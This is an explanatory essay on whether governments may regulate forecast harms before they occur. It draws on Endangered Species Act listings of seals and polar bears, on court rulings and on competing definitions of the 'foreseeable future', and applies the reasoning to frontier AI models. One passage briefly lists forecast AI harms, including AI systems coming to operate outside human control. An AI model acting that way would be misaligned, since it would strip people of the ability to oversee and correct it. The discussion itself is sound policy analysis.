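# Can projected future harms justify regulatory action before they are observed?

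## The question and the legal ideas it rests on

Some laws let a government act against a harm that experts forecast but nobody has yet seen. The clearest American example is the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which covers both species in danger of extinction now and "threatened" species, which are likely to reach that point "within the foreseeable future".

In December 2012 the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency that applies the Act to seals, listed a population of bearded seals as threatened. About 155,000 of them lived in and around the Bering and Chukchi Seas. The government scientists who reviewed the evidence rated the present risks to the population as "low or very low", according to the listing rule, *Endangered and Threatened Species* (2012). But bearded seals give birth, nurse their pups and moult on ice over shallow water, and climate models projected that by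 2095 the spring ice would have vanished from several of their breeding areas. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the listing in *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016). In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Alaska Oil and Gas Association (2017) complained that the agency had listed "a healthy and abundant species" based on speculation.

Could a government restrict an AI model because experts forecast that it will hurt people, even if it has not yet hurt anyone? The answer depends on several legal ideas that are easy to confuse.

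### Rules before harm and liability after it

Under liability, a person who suffers harm sues whoever caused it, and a court can order compensation. The prospect of paying gives people a reason to be careful beforehand. Under regulation, a government sets rules in advance, and an agency enforces them whether or not anyone has come to harm. For example, a driver can be fined for speeding on an empty road under regulation, while a cyclist knocked down by a driver can seek damages under liability. Lawyers often call rules that apply before the event *ex ante* and remedies after it *ex post*.

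Whether liability or regulation works better depends on the danger. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), an economic analysis of accident law, identifies four considerations: whether the government or the private party knows more about the danger, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

An injurer's inability to pay matters most for very large harms. Suppose a company with assets of $10 billion runs an activity that has a one in a thousand chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. The company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, a tenth of society's. If it considers only its own finances, it will spend no more than that on prevention. The gap widens if the company might also escape suit.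 After an epidemic, for example, it might be very hard to prove who started it and which tools they used. Some harms, such as the extinction of a population, also can't be undone by any award of damages.

In the working paper behind that article, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. That is some support for acting early, but not a general case for regulation over liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation also falls short because the regulator does not know enough about the risk, and that using both generally works better than using either alone. The regulator's ignorance is a serious worry with AI, where the developer usually knows far more about a new model than any official does.

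### Statute, agency and court

Regulation in the United States normally involves three institutions. The first is a legislature (Congress, or a state legislature such as California's), which writes a statute setting out which harm matters, what must be true before anyone may act, and who decides whether it is true. For seals, Congress gave that decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the Fisheries Service. Congress also told the agency to use the best data available, so officials decide on existing evidence and need not wait for better.

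An agency is a body of officials and specialists that has only the powers a statute grants it. It also does the forecasting. For the decision on bearded seals, eleven scientists, most of them marine mammal biologists and one a climate scientist, reviewed what was known about the animals. Outside experts then criticised their work, and the agency read thousands of public comments and held hearings in three Alaskan towns before it decided.

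After an agency decides, courts review its decision without making a forecast of their own. In the seal case, they asked whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice. A federal trial judge in Alaska struck the listing down in 2014, partly because the agency could not say how far the population would fall, at what level it would be threatened with extinction, or how likely it was to reach that level. The Ninth Circuit reversed him. It reasoned that Congress had not required those figures, and that demanding data that did not exist would have forced the agency to wait for the decline it was meant to prevent. The two courts disagreed mostly about how much proof the statute required.

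### Hazard, risk, forecast and observed harm

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it is most useful when it includes a date and a probability. An observed harm is one that has already happened and that somebody has recorded.

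For the seals, the hazard was the loss of sea ice. The risk was the chance that this loss would put the population in danger of extinction, combined with how bad that would be. The spring ice was forecast to disappear at the end of the century. An observed harm would have been a fall in the number of seals, and the industry and the State of Alaska stressed that none had occurred.

But the agency had measurements showing that the hazard was growing. By September 2010, summer ice in the seals' range was 40% below its long-term average, but the harm still existed only in projections. Much of the argument about AI concerns the same kind of situation. When a laboratory test finds that a model can break into a computer system, the tester has measured a hazard, but can only forecast how often people will use the model that way and how much damage they will do.

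### What a trigger contains

A trigger is the condition that must be met before a legal duty or power applies. When the harm lies in the future, its probability, timing and severity matter. In the species law, "likely" sets the required probability, and the Fisheries Service read it, with the court's approval, as "more likely than not". The "foreseeable future" sets the time frame, and the required severity is danger of extinction.

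Legislators can specify how severe a harm must be while leaving its probability and timing vague. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which applies to large AI developers, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that is "foreseeable and material", but gives no percentage or date. In the wording that the California Assembly analysed, the harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage on the scale of $1 billion.

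The probability of a harm depends on the period considered. A disaster with a steady 2% chance of happening in any year has about an 18% chance of happening at least once in ten years, and about a 51% chance in thirty-five. Under a "more likely than not" rule, an official could act on this danger if allowed to look thirty-five years ahead, but not if limited to ten, even though the danger and the evidence are the same. The forecast window, which is the stretch of future over which a decision-maker treats predictions as reliable enough to act on, can therefore determine by itself whether the official may act.

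A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of 1,000 deaths. If the law allows regulation only when harm is likely, officials can act on the second danger but not the first, however many deaths the first could cause. Legislators who fear rare catastrophes can lower the required probability as the severity rises, but officials could then act on many dangers that will never materialise.

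Meeting a trigger also need not bring heavy restrictions. In the same document that listed the seals, the Fisheries Service withdrew the special protective rules it had proposed for them. The population was large, the threat was slow and another statute already protected marine mammals, so the agency expected little benefit from more rules. It designated protected habitat only later, and after a further lawsuit an appeals court reinstated that designation in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alaskan Seal Critical Habitat Designations Reinstated on Appeal* (2026). A trigger for AI could likewise lead to anything from a duty to publish test results to a ban on release. A forecast too weak to justify a ban might still be strong enough to justify a duty to publish.

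### Frontier models and the harms forecast from them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence when its developer builds it. These general-purpose models can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. This year's frontier model may be unremarkable in two years, so a law needs a more stable definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's legislators set a threshold of more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) for training, including later fine-tuning. Computation is only a rough measure of capability. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computation during use, and a training threshold does not count computation during use.

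Three harms recur in forecasts about these models. A model could help people without expert training to make or release a biological weapon. It could find weaknesses in software and exploit them in cyberattacks large enough to disable essential services. One or more AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

Some of these harms are closer to being observed than others. Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in cyber operations, so forecasts there concern the scale of the harm more than its kind. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a finding that such help is likely, and it remains hard to say how much the need for materials still holds an attacker back.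 In the same survey, which used evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Later models have to be assessed separately.

### Two questions that need separate answers

The question of whether a government may restrict an AI model because of a forecast has two parts. The first is legal and asks whether any law allows the government to act on that kind of forecast. A lawyer answers it by reading the statute and the court decisions about it. The second is whether the particular forecast is good enough, which requires examining its data, its methods, and how well similar predictions have turned out.

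The Pacific walrus case shows that an agency can have the legal power to act on a forecast and still decline to act because it considers the forecast too uncertain. Walruses also depend on Arctic sea ice, and the same Act covers them, but a different agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, decides whether to list them. It refused to do so in October 2017, although it had used its power to act on a climate forecast for the polar bear in 2008. The agency said it could not reliably predict how much shrinking ice would affect walruses, according to Popular Science's *The fate of future endangered species could hinge on a semantic argument*. Its own 2011 assessment had reached the opposite conclusion. Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity, which had petitioned for the listing, objected that an official who wants to avoid acting can always use uncertainty to imagine a convenient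 future. He may well have been right about the walrus, but either way the dispute was over the quality of the forecast.

The obstacle to regulating AI under the species law is legal, because the Act applies to fish, wildlife and plants and gives no agency power over AI. Even a flawless forecast that a model would help cause an epidemic would not change that. A government that wanted to restrict the model would need authority from another law.

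The species law is useful here only as a model of reasoning. For decades, officials applying it have had to make decisions from uncertain forecasts, subject to review by judges, and explain how far ahead they looked, which data they trusted and what they did not know. The model is limited because the seal listing set no cap on greenhouse gases, and the agency's projections assumed that nobody else would set a new one either. A restriction on an AI model would fall directly on the company that makes the dangerous product, and the company could reasonably ask for better evidence than the seal biologists had.

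## How the species-listing test works

Officials listed the bearded seal under section 4 of the Endangered Species Act, which governs how a species gains the Act's protection. The Act defines a threatened species as one "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future" in all or a significant portion of its range.

To find that a species is threatened, officials must predict that it will be in serious danger of extinction soon enough for that danger to count as foreseeable, but not that it will die out. Whether a species is in danger of extinction already depends partly on what happens next, so officials are predicting a future risk, which itself rests on a forecast of later events.

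### From petition to decision

Any interested person, such as a conservation group, can petition the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service, depending on the species, to list it. Either agency can also consider a species without a petition. The agency first screens a petition, and it must decide within 12 months of receiving it whether listing is warranted. If so, it proposes a rule, takes public comments and makes a final decision within a time limit also set by the Act.

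During the review, biologists look for five causes, any one of which can justify a listing. The first, in the Act's words, is the "present or threatened destruction, modification, or curtailment" of a species' habitat or range. The word "threatened" lets officials count damage that has not happened yet. The other four are overuse by people, disease or predation, weak existing regulation, and anything else, natural or man-made, that affects the species' survival.

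Officials must rely solely on the best scientific and commercial data available. Congress added this requirement in 1982, and legislators wrote in the accompanying report that economic considerations "have no relevance" to listing. In *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2024), the Federal Register notice of their current listing rules, the two agencies explain that they must list any species that meets the definition, whatever the cost. When one commenter asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to delay listing the California spotted owl until it had finished a full economic analysis, the agencies replied that weighing such information would break the law.

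Because the agencies can't wait for better data, they will sometimes list a species on evidence that later turns out to be wrong. In 2010 the Fish and Wildlife Service reported that new surveys of the Utah valvata snail had found more populations, over a wider area, than anyone knew of when the agency listed the snail. The Act provides for such mistakes by requiring the agencies to review each listed species at least once every five years.

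Deadlines don't guarantee a decision, though. In November 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued over final listing rules that it says are overdue, including one for the eastern hellbender, a large salamander. Its *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) counted three species that the Fish and Wildlife Service had protected since the presidential term began in January 2025, all under court order, against an average of 34 a year since 1973. The group is a party to the case, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. cancels protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026) supports the general picture, reporting in July that the government had added no species so far during the term.

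### How far ahead officials may look

Congress never defined the "foreseeable future". The agencies' working definition comes from a legal opinion (M-37021) that the Interior Department's Solicitor, its chief lawyer, issued on 16 January 2009. Under that opinion, officials may look only as far ahead as the best available data allow them to make reliable predictions.

According to the agencies' summary in the Federal Register, the Solicitor drew on dictionary definitions of "foreseeable", including "lying within the range for which forecasts are possible". "Reliable" means good enough to give "a reasonable degree of confidence in the prediction", not certainty, in light of the Act's purpose of conserving species. Officials may use experts' professional judgment, but they must record the basis for it.

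An official following the opinion works out how far ahead the data support a prediction of each threat, then does the same for the species' response, which may lag behind the threat by several generations. Suppose biologists can reliably predict logging in a forest for ten years, because the companies have published their plans, and warming for sixty. They use each forecast for its own period, since the opinion doesn't require the same period for both, and combine the results into one conclusion about the species.

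The opinion therefore sets no standard number of years, and officials need not name one even for a particular species. The Solicitor found that Congress had deliberately avoided a uniform period. But the further ahead officials look, the more they have to explain why their predictions still hold. If they conclude that a trend is reliable only for a certain time, extending it further is speculation and cannot support a listing.

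A flexible window has an advantage over a fixed one because twenty years covers many generations of an insect but less than one generation of some tortoises. Its serious weakness is that its length depends on how much scientists know as well as on how much danger the species is in. A well-studied animal with a slow, measurable problem may get a window of many decades, while an obscure one in greater danger may get a short window because nobody has collected the data.

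### Three versions of the same idea

The agencies relied on the Solicitor's opinion alone until 2019, when they wrote a definition of the foreseeable future into their regulations. They changed it in 2024, and in November 2025 they proposed to change it back. A House committee has also approved a bill, H.R. 1897, that would put a different definition into the Act.

Under the 2024 regulation, the foreseeable future extends "as far into the future as" the agencies "can make reasonably reliable predictions" about the threats and the species' responses. An earlier draft referred to information on which the agencies could "reasonably rely". Commenters complained that this wording was vague and might make the period limitless, so the agencies returned to language closer to the Solicitor's.

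Under the 2019 regulation, the window extends "only so far" as the agencies can reasonably conclude that both the threats and the species' responses to them are "likely". "Only so far" sets the same kind of limit as "as far", though it sounds stricter. The important change is the word "likely". In 2024 the agencies asked first how well they could predict, and then whether the harm was likely. The 2019 wording includes likelihood in the definition of the window, so a harm may have to be likely before officials can consider it at all.

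The agencies said they made the 2024 change partly because the older text seemed to create a new requirement, when the foreseeable future was only supposed to set the period over which they examined the evidence. In the Federal Register (2025), under a new administration, they argued for the older text, saying it tied that period more clearly to what the data could show. They also worried that readers of the 2024 version might think a reliable prediction of either the threat or the species' response was enough. This argument is weak, since the 2024 sentence joins the two with "and".

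The version of H.R. 1897 printed in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *ESA Amendments Act of 2025* (2026) instead defines the foreseeable future as the period within which the Secretary can determine that one of the five factors "is likely to occur with respect to the species". This definition does not mention the species' response. Read literally, it could produce a longer period than the 2019 regulation would, because officials can often predict that a habitat will shrink well before they can predict how its animals will respond.

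But the bill would also restrict the evidence. It defines the best available data to include models and analyses that scientists apply "without reliance on precautionary assumptions in favor of a species". A precautionary assumption resolves scientific uncertainty in favour of whoever or whatever might be harmed. For example, if the evidence supports both a mild and a severe estimate, a biologist makes a precautionary assumption by using the severe one to be safe.

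### The three versions applied to one species

A hypothetical newt lives only in cold mountain springs and is common today. Biologists know of two dangers it will face before 2060, and their data on both are good enough for all the figures below to count as reasonably reliable predictions.

There is an 80% chance that most of the springs will dry up. If they do, there is a 50% chance that the newt will be in danger of extinction, so drying alone creates a 40% chance of that outcome. There is also a 30% chance that a fungus now killing newts elsewhere will reach the springs, which would certainly put the newt in danger of extinction. If the two threats are independent, the newt has a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) of escaping both, and so a 58% chance of being in danger of extinction by 2060.

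The newt is threatened under the 2024 regulation. The predictions are reliable through 2060, so the window extends to that year, and a 58% chance makes the outcome more likely than not.

A strict reading of the 2019 regulation gives the opposite answer. The springs will probably dry up, but the newt would then have only a 50% chance of ending up in danger, and "likely" means more than 50%. The fungus will probably never arrive. Neither danger combines a likely threat with a likely response, so officials can't count either of them, although together they make endangerment likely. Officials could instead read the regulation loosely and consider all the threats and responses together, which would again give 58%. It isn't clear which reading they would choose. In 2025 the agencies described the two regulations as largely the same, which favours the loose reading, but they also stressed that threats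 and responses must both be likely.

Under H.R. 1897, the window extends to 2060 because the drying of the springs is a listed factor and is 80% likely. The newt's overall chance of endangerment is still 58%, so it qualifies as threatened. On these facts, the bill gives the newt more protection than the strict reading of the 2019 regulation does, although critics expected the bill to weaken protection.

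The result changes if the evidence is weaker. Suppose the 50% figure comes from a single laboratory experiment, and biologists could defend anything from 10% to 50%. If an official picks 50% to be safe, the overall chance of endangerment is still 58%, but the official has made a precautionary assumption, which the bill forbids. Using the midpoint, 30%, gives a 24% chance of endangerment from the drying. The newt's chance of escaping both dangers is then 0.76 × 0.7, or about 53%, so its overall chance of endangerment falls to 47%.

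| Wording | Does the window reach 2060? | Result if the drying figure is 50% | Result if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 regulation | Yes, because the predictions are reliable | Threatened (58%) | Not threatened (47%) |
| 2019 regulation and 2025 proposal, read strictly | No, because neither danger has both a likely threat and a likely response | Not threatened | Not threatened |
| H.R. 1897 | Yes, because the drying is likely | Threatened (58%), unless the figure is a precautionary assumption | Not threatened (47%) |

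As of November 2026, the Act did not expressly ban precautionary assumptions, but officials were still not free to pick 50%. When the agencies adopted the 2024 regulation, they wrote that they must avoid "speculation and presumption". An official who chose the top of the range would have to show that it was a reliable prediction, not just a cautious one. The bill may therefore differ less from the existing rules in practice than in wording.

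Supporters of the ban can reasonably say that officials who always choose the severe estimate will list many species that are in no real danger. But choosing the midpoint isn't neutral either if wrongly leaving a species off the list does much more harm than wrongly adding one. The government can't reverse an extinction, but it can remove a snail from the list when new surveys find more snails.

### Which version is in force

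The 2024 wording on the foreseeable future still appears to govern. On 21 November 2025 the agencies proposed restoring the 2019 text, and they took comments until 22 December. They don't appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, though the Fish and Wildlife Service has finalized its own two proposals from the same day, on protections for threatened species and the boundaries of protected habitat. If the agencies do restore the 2019 text, the change will apply only to later decisions and won't reopen old listings.

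H.R. 1897 has not passed. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Committee on Natural Resources, introduced it in March 2025, and his committee sent it to the full House a year later. House leaders cancelled a vote planned for 22 April 2026 after some Republicans were reluctant to support it, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Major Earth Day Win,' House GOP Cancels Vote*. Westerman hoped to bring it back within a couple of weeks. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Rollback of the Endangered Species Act Pulled from House* (2026) also said it could return, but there seems to have been no vote since. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

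Besides changing the definitions, the bill would have replaced the 12-month deadline with a national work plan that ranked species by priority. Species that scientists know little about would have gone into the lowest-priority group, and officials could have left them there for up to five years past their scheduled dates. That would have undone much of the rule that officials must decide based on the data they have.

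Congress has passed a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which runs to nearly 500 pages and is mostly about permits for energy projects. The House approved it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026 (Brown, *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*, 2026). President Trump had said he would sign it but had not done so as of 3 December (HPPR, *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews*, 2026).

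That bill also defines the best available data. According to Legal 500's *Permitting Reform Bill Would Amend ESA* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the bill as introduced, the definition covers all relevant and objective information, including models that account for uncertainty, and agencies are to apply it impartially and "without policy-driven bias". This resembles the definition in H.R. 1897, although the summary mentions no ban on precautionary assumptions and no new definition of the foreseeable future. In Center for Biological Diversity's *Hundreds of Organizations Oppose Endangered Species Attacks in Permitting Legislation* (2026), opponents argued that the bill would weaken the Act's scientific standard. If judges treat a cautious estimate as policy-driven bias, the newt's 50% figure would be hard to defend under this bill too.

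### What a listing restricts

The Act protects endangered and threatened species differently. Section 9 automatically prohibits anyone from "taking" an endangered animal, which includes hunting, wounding, trapping and killing it. For threatened species, these prohibitions are not automatic. Instead, section 4(d) directs the government to issue whatever regulations it considers "necessary and advisable" for conservation, which may include all or only some of the section 9 prohibitions.

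The Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a "blanket rule" for animals in 1975 and for plants in 1977. The rule gave a species newly listed as threatened most of the protections of an endangered one unless officials wrote a special rule for it. The first Trump administration dropped the blanket rule in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2024, and the Fish and Wildlife Service abolished it again in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), the change applies to species that the agency lists as threatened after 20 August 2026. Species already on the list keep their protections for now. The Fisheries Service has always decided protections species by species, without a blanket rule.

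The Fish and Wildlife Service intends to issue each special rule together with the listing, but it set no deadline. A species could therefore be listed as threatened for some time without any legal ban on killing it. About 30 species, including the monarch butterfly, were awaiting a decision on threatened status when the blanket rule ended.

Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, which had sued to end the blanket rule, told the Los Angeles Times that the rule gave landowners too little reason to help a species recover. They faced the same restrictions after the species improved from endangered to threatened. That argument applies to species recovering from endangered status, but a species listed because of a forecast is usually declining. Noah Greenwald, whose group petitioned to list the walrus, warned in the same article that exempting industries that destroy habitat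 would often mean exempting the main threat to a species. He was objecting to a companion rule on protected habitat, but companies could also seek exemptions from the special rules.

Officials may not consider costs when they decide whether a species is threatened, but under the July rule they must weigh economic effects when they decide which protections are necessary and advisable. The forecast is supposed to remain a scientific question, separate from the later debate over how to respond.

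Section 7 protects species regardless of section 4(d). It requires federal agencies to consult the wildlife agencies to make sure that nothing they carry out, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise a threatened or endangered species. A federal agency planning a dam near the newt's springs would have to consult, but the requirement wouldn't apply to a farmer who pumped the springs dry without needing a federal permit or federal money.

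The farmer might not be breaking the law even if the newt were endangered. Until September 2026, regulations defined the "harm" that counts as taking to include habitat damage that actually kills or injures wildlife, but the agencies have withdrawn that definition. According to Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of “Harm”*, a Fish and Wildlife Service memo limits taking to acts that someone purposely directs at a particular animal. Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule* reports seven lawsuits challenging the change, so the narrower reading may not last. While it does, a forecast of habitat loss can still put a species on the list, but the listing does less to stop private landowners from causing the loss.

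### Where the test expects gradual change

All three wordings work best when the threat has already been observed over time. To decide how far ahead to look, officials need to identify the threat, project it from measurements or models, and know something about how the species will respond. Sea ice loss suits this method well because scientists have measured it for decades and understand its causes.

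A danger without that kind of record may not count at all. Suppose the fungus that threatens the newt is new, and biologists have no data on how it spreads. They cannot reliably estimate its arrival, so officials have to leave it out. Only the 40% chance from the drying remains, and the newt does not qualify as threatened under any of the three wordings. It loses its protection only because biologists know less about the fungus, even though the fungus is just as dangerous.

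The Solicitor's opinion also treats the near future as easier to predict than the distant future, so officials must justify a long window more fully than a short one. That is reasonable for a trend, where errors build up over time, but less reasonable for a sudden event. If a disease has the same small chance of arriving in any year, a prediction for thirty years ahead is no more speculative than one for next year. If something unprecedented is about to happen, next year may be harder to predict than any later year.

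The Act's timetable also suits slow changes better than sudden ones. Apart from a separate power to list species in an emergency, it gives officials a year to answer a petition, more time to finish a rule, and up to five years between reviews. That is fast enough for a seal population whose breeding ice is disappearing over eighty years, but a fungus could wipe out a newt population in one summer, before the answer to a petition is due.

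## What courts accepted as proof of a future decline

The loss of Arctic sea ice has led to several lawsuits over how much an agency must prove about a decline that hasn't happened yet. An early one concerned the polar bear, which the Fish and Wildlife Service listed as threatened in May 2008. An estimated 20,000 to 25,000 bears lived around the Arctic at the time.

### Polar bears and the middle of the century

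The agency reasoned that polar bears need sea ice to hunt seals, find mates and travel, and that the ice was already shrinking and would shrink much further as the climate warmed. It concluded that the species would probably be in danger of extinction within 45 years. A hunting organisation, the State of Alaska and others sued, arguing that the evidence did not support this conclusion. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected all their arguments in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing and Section 4(d) Rule* (2013).

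Officials set the window at 45 years based on how long the main climate models agreed. The projections were fairly consistent until about 2050, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the air and the emissions scenarios stay close together until then. After that the projections diverged, because they depend on future population growth, technology and government regulation.

The challengers said the agency had failed to justify using 45 years as the foreseeable future. They proposed defining it as the furthest point to which the agency could reliably assess the species' condition. The court found no legal authority for that definition and added that 45 years would satisfy it anyway.

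The challengers had a stronger argument against the forecasts of the polar bear population. The U.S. Geological Survey had built two models. One applied today's density of bears on the ice to the smaller area of ice expected later. It assumed that this density would never change, which the Survey itself called "almost certainly not valid". The other model included more of the dangers bears face, but the Fish and Wildlife Service described it as an early prototype that needed more work.

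The court let the agency use both models. Officials had published the models' weaknesses and used the models only to confirm the direction and rough size of a decline they had already forecast from other evidence. If the listing had depended on either model, the agency would have had to defend that model much more fully. The Survey thought the models supported a stronger conclusion than the agency drew. The prototype indicated that bears in two of the four Arctic regions would most likely be extinct within the foreseeable future.

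The challengers also complained that the agency never said how many bears would have to disappear before the species counted as endangered. They relied on *Defenders of Wildlife v. Norton*, a 2001 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that losing a set percentage of habitat does not automatically qualify a species for listing, because an animal with a very large range might lose much of it and still do well. But the agency had explained that polar bears would not do well with less ice, because they would have to swim further, compete for less food and come into conflict with people more often. Their numbers were falling in Western Hudson Bay, near the southern edge of their range, where the ice already melts completely each summer. Experts expected females there to become too weak to reproduce at a meaningful rate.

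The agency had already observed in one part of the Arctic the harm it forecast for the rest, which made the polar bear an easier case than the seals that followed. It was also easier because the challengers did not dispute the climate science or the biology, and their lawyer conceded at the hearing that the agency had used the best available data. Thirteen of the fourteen outside scientists who reviewed the proposal had found it thorough and balanced. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether a forecast that experts seriously disputed would have been good enough.

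One argument concerned the word "likely", which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses for a probability of roughly two-thirds to 90%. The challengers argued that because the agency had mentioned this scale, it should have applied it to the bears. The court replied that the agency had used the scale only for its climate predictions, and that "likely" kept its ordinary meaning when describing the fate of the species. An official could therefore combine a climate forecast that used the scale with a biological forecast that had no numerical probability. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2013 (*Safari Club Int'l v. Jewell*).

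### Protecting the bear without regulating emissions

The listing did almost nothing about the cause of the danger. The same day, the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a special rule under section 4(d) setting out the bear's protections. Dirk Kempthorne, the Secretary of the Interior, said the rule ensured that nobody would use the Act "inappropriately to regulate greenhouse gas emissions" (Anchorage Daily News, 2008).

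The rule banned harming polar bears, with two exceptions. An activity already allowed under the Marine Mammal Protection Act or the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species needed no further permission under the Endangered Species Act. Accidental harm to a bear was also not an offence under the Endangered Species Act if the activity that caused it was inside the United States but outside the bear's range. An oil company drilling in Alaska could therefore still violate that Act by harming bears near its rigs, but the owner of a coal plant in Ohio could not violate it by contributing to the melting of their ice.

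Conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency couldn't provide for the bear's conservation while ignoring greenhouse gases, which it had itself identified as the reason the ice was disappearing. The judge in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing and § 4(d) Rule* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2011) wrote that he understood their frustration but ruled against them on this point. The agency had concluded that section 4(d) was not a useful or appropriate tool against global emissions, and the groups had offered no compelling evidence that it was. He still cancelled the rule, because the agency had adopted it without an environmental review. The agency then carried out the review and brought back the same terms in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Special Rule for the Polar Bear* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2013).

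The 2013 rule says that federal agencies must consult under section 7 about any action that may affect polar bears, wherever the action takes place. But Kempthorne had said in 2008 that activities outside Alaska needed no consultation, since nobody had shown that they affected individual bears. If officials took that view, agencies would seldom have to consult about a source of emissions. *Polar bear rule leaves threatened species vulnerable* (2013), a statement the campaign group Defenders of Wildlife released on the day of the rule, said that the rule made the duty to consult essentially useless because officials could no longer consider carbon emissions. That complaint was more accurate about practice than about the rule's text, which doesn't support it.

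Kempthorne's position was compatible with the listing because the two decisions required different evidence. A forecast can be strong enough to show that a danger exists without showing whose activities should be restricted. Listing the bear required officials to predict how the world's emissions would affect a species, whereas penalising the owner of one power plant would have required them to trace that plant's emissions to the injury of particular bears. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service noted in 2013 that anyone bringing such a lawsuit would face "a high burden of scientific proof".

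### Seals and the end of the century

The Fisheries Service's forecast for the bearded seal ran to 2095, about forty years beyond the one for the polar bear. In its earlier decisions on animals that live on sea ice, the agency had ended its forecasts at 2050. The oil industry and the State of Alaska argued that it had changed its practice without good reason and was relying on guesswork.

Agency scientists knew the later projections were weaker. To compensate, they ran a medium and a high emissions scenario and projected the ice for each month from March to July, decade by decade. They also checked the climate models against observed ice. Six models performed reliably in the Chukchi and East Siberian Seas and four in the Beaufort and eastern Bering Seas, but only one in the western Bering Sea. An outside reviewer warned that scientists were greatly underestimating the uncertainty of an 80-year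 prediction about seals. The Ninth Circuit quoted this warning in its 2016 ruling but still upheld the listing.

The court accepted the projections partly because everyone in the case, including the challengers, agreed that the ice would melt, though they disagreed about how fast, how much and with what consequences. The court also noticed that the listing didn't really depend on the distant projections. By the middle of the century, most of the seals' habitat would have lost most or all of its ice in the months when they give birth and nurse, and the losses would be devastating even if warming stopped in 2050. The trial judge had missed this because he had considered only the later projections.

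The court held that an agency may lengthen its forecast window if it admits the change and gives reasons. The Fisheries Service had admitted the change and explained that it was following the Solicitor's 2009 opinion.

The trial judge had demanded figures for the size and probability of the decline. It would be reasonable to ask for these in an ordinary risk assessment, but nobody could calculate them without a firm number for the current population. The agency could give only a range, because bearded seals are spread thinly over a huge area and spend much of their time under water.

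The appeals court objected that the trial judge's rule would have made officials wait until the decline happened. Alaska's agencies had in effect proposed waiting, recommending that the government refuse to list any of the ice seals and reconsider in 20 to 50 years. The court answered that the law requires the best data available, not the best data possible. The rule would also have excluded any animal that is hard to count, however obvious the danger to it.

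The agency still had to explain how losing ice would hurt the seals. It predicted that mothers would have to give birth and nurse on shore, where polar bears and walruses could reach the pups. It also predicted that seals following the ice into deeper water would find less food on the sea floor. The court distinguished the case from the 2001 decision about habitat percentages because of this explanation.

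The trial judge's worry was still fair. Most of the reviewers and studies supported the view that losing ice would harm bearded seals, but a species can be harmed without being in danger of extinction. Officials could point to a polar bear population in Western Hudson Bay that had declined as it lost ice, but they had no such example for bearded seals. The appeals court held that they did not have to show the size of the threat. It is hard to see how anyone can judge that a species will probably be in danger of extinction without a rough estimate of the harm. The court was right that the judge had asked for impossible precision, but its own wording could allow an agency to offer almost no estimate.

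Other judges may have shared that doubt. In *Alaska Oil and Gas Ass'n v. Wilbur Ross* (2018), a different Ninth Circuit panel upheld the Fisheries Service's listing of the Arctic ringed seal, which relied on projections running to 2100. It reversed the same trial judge, who had struck down this listing too. In a short opinion that sets no precedent, the panel said it was bound by the bearded seal ruling, though it "may have reached a different conclusion" otherwise. The decision is therefore weak evidence that judges find century-long forecasts convincing. It mainly shows that the bearded seal ruling settled the question for the western states.

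The government also objected that the trial judge had counted the lack of protective rules for the ringed seal against the agency. The panel reversed without discussing this objection. The forecast had led to a legal status for the ringed seal but little else, as it had for the bearded seal.

### A beetle with two decades to spare

The Alaskan challengers thought the agency had acted too early. Those in the American burying beetle case complained that officials had relaxed the beetle's protection too soon, despite their own grim forecast.

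The American burying beetle had lost 90% of its range by the 1970s, and biologists knew of only two populations when the Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1989. Surveys later found many more populations. In 2020 the agency reclassified the beetle as threatened because it judged that the species faced little risk of extinction in the near term but would probably be in danger later.

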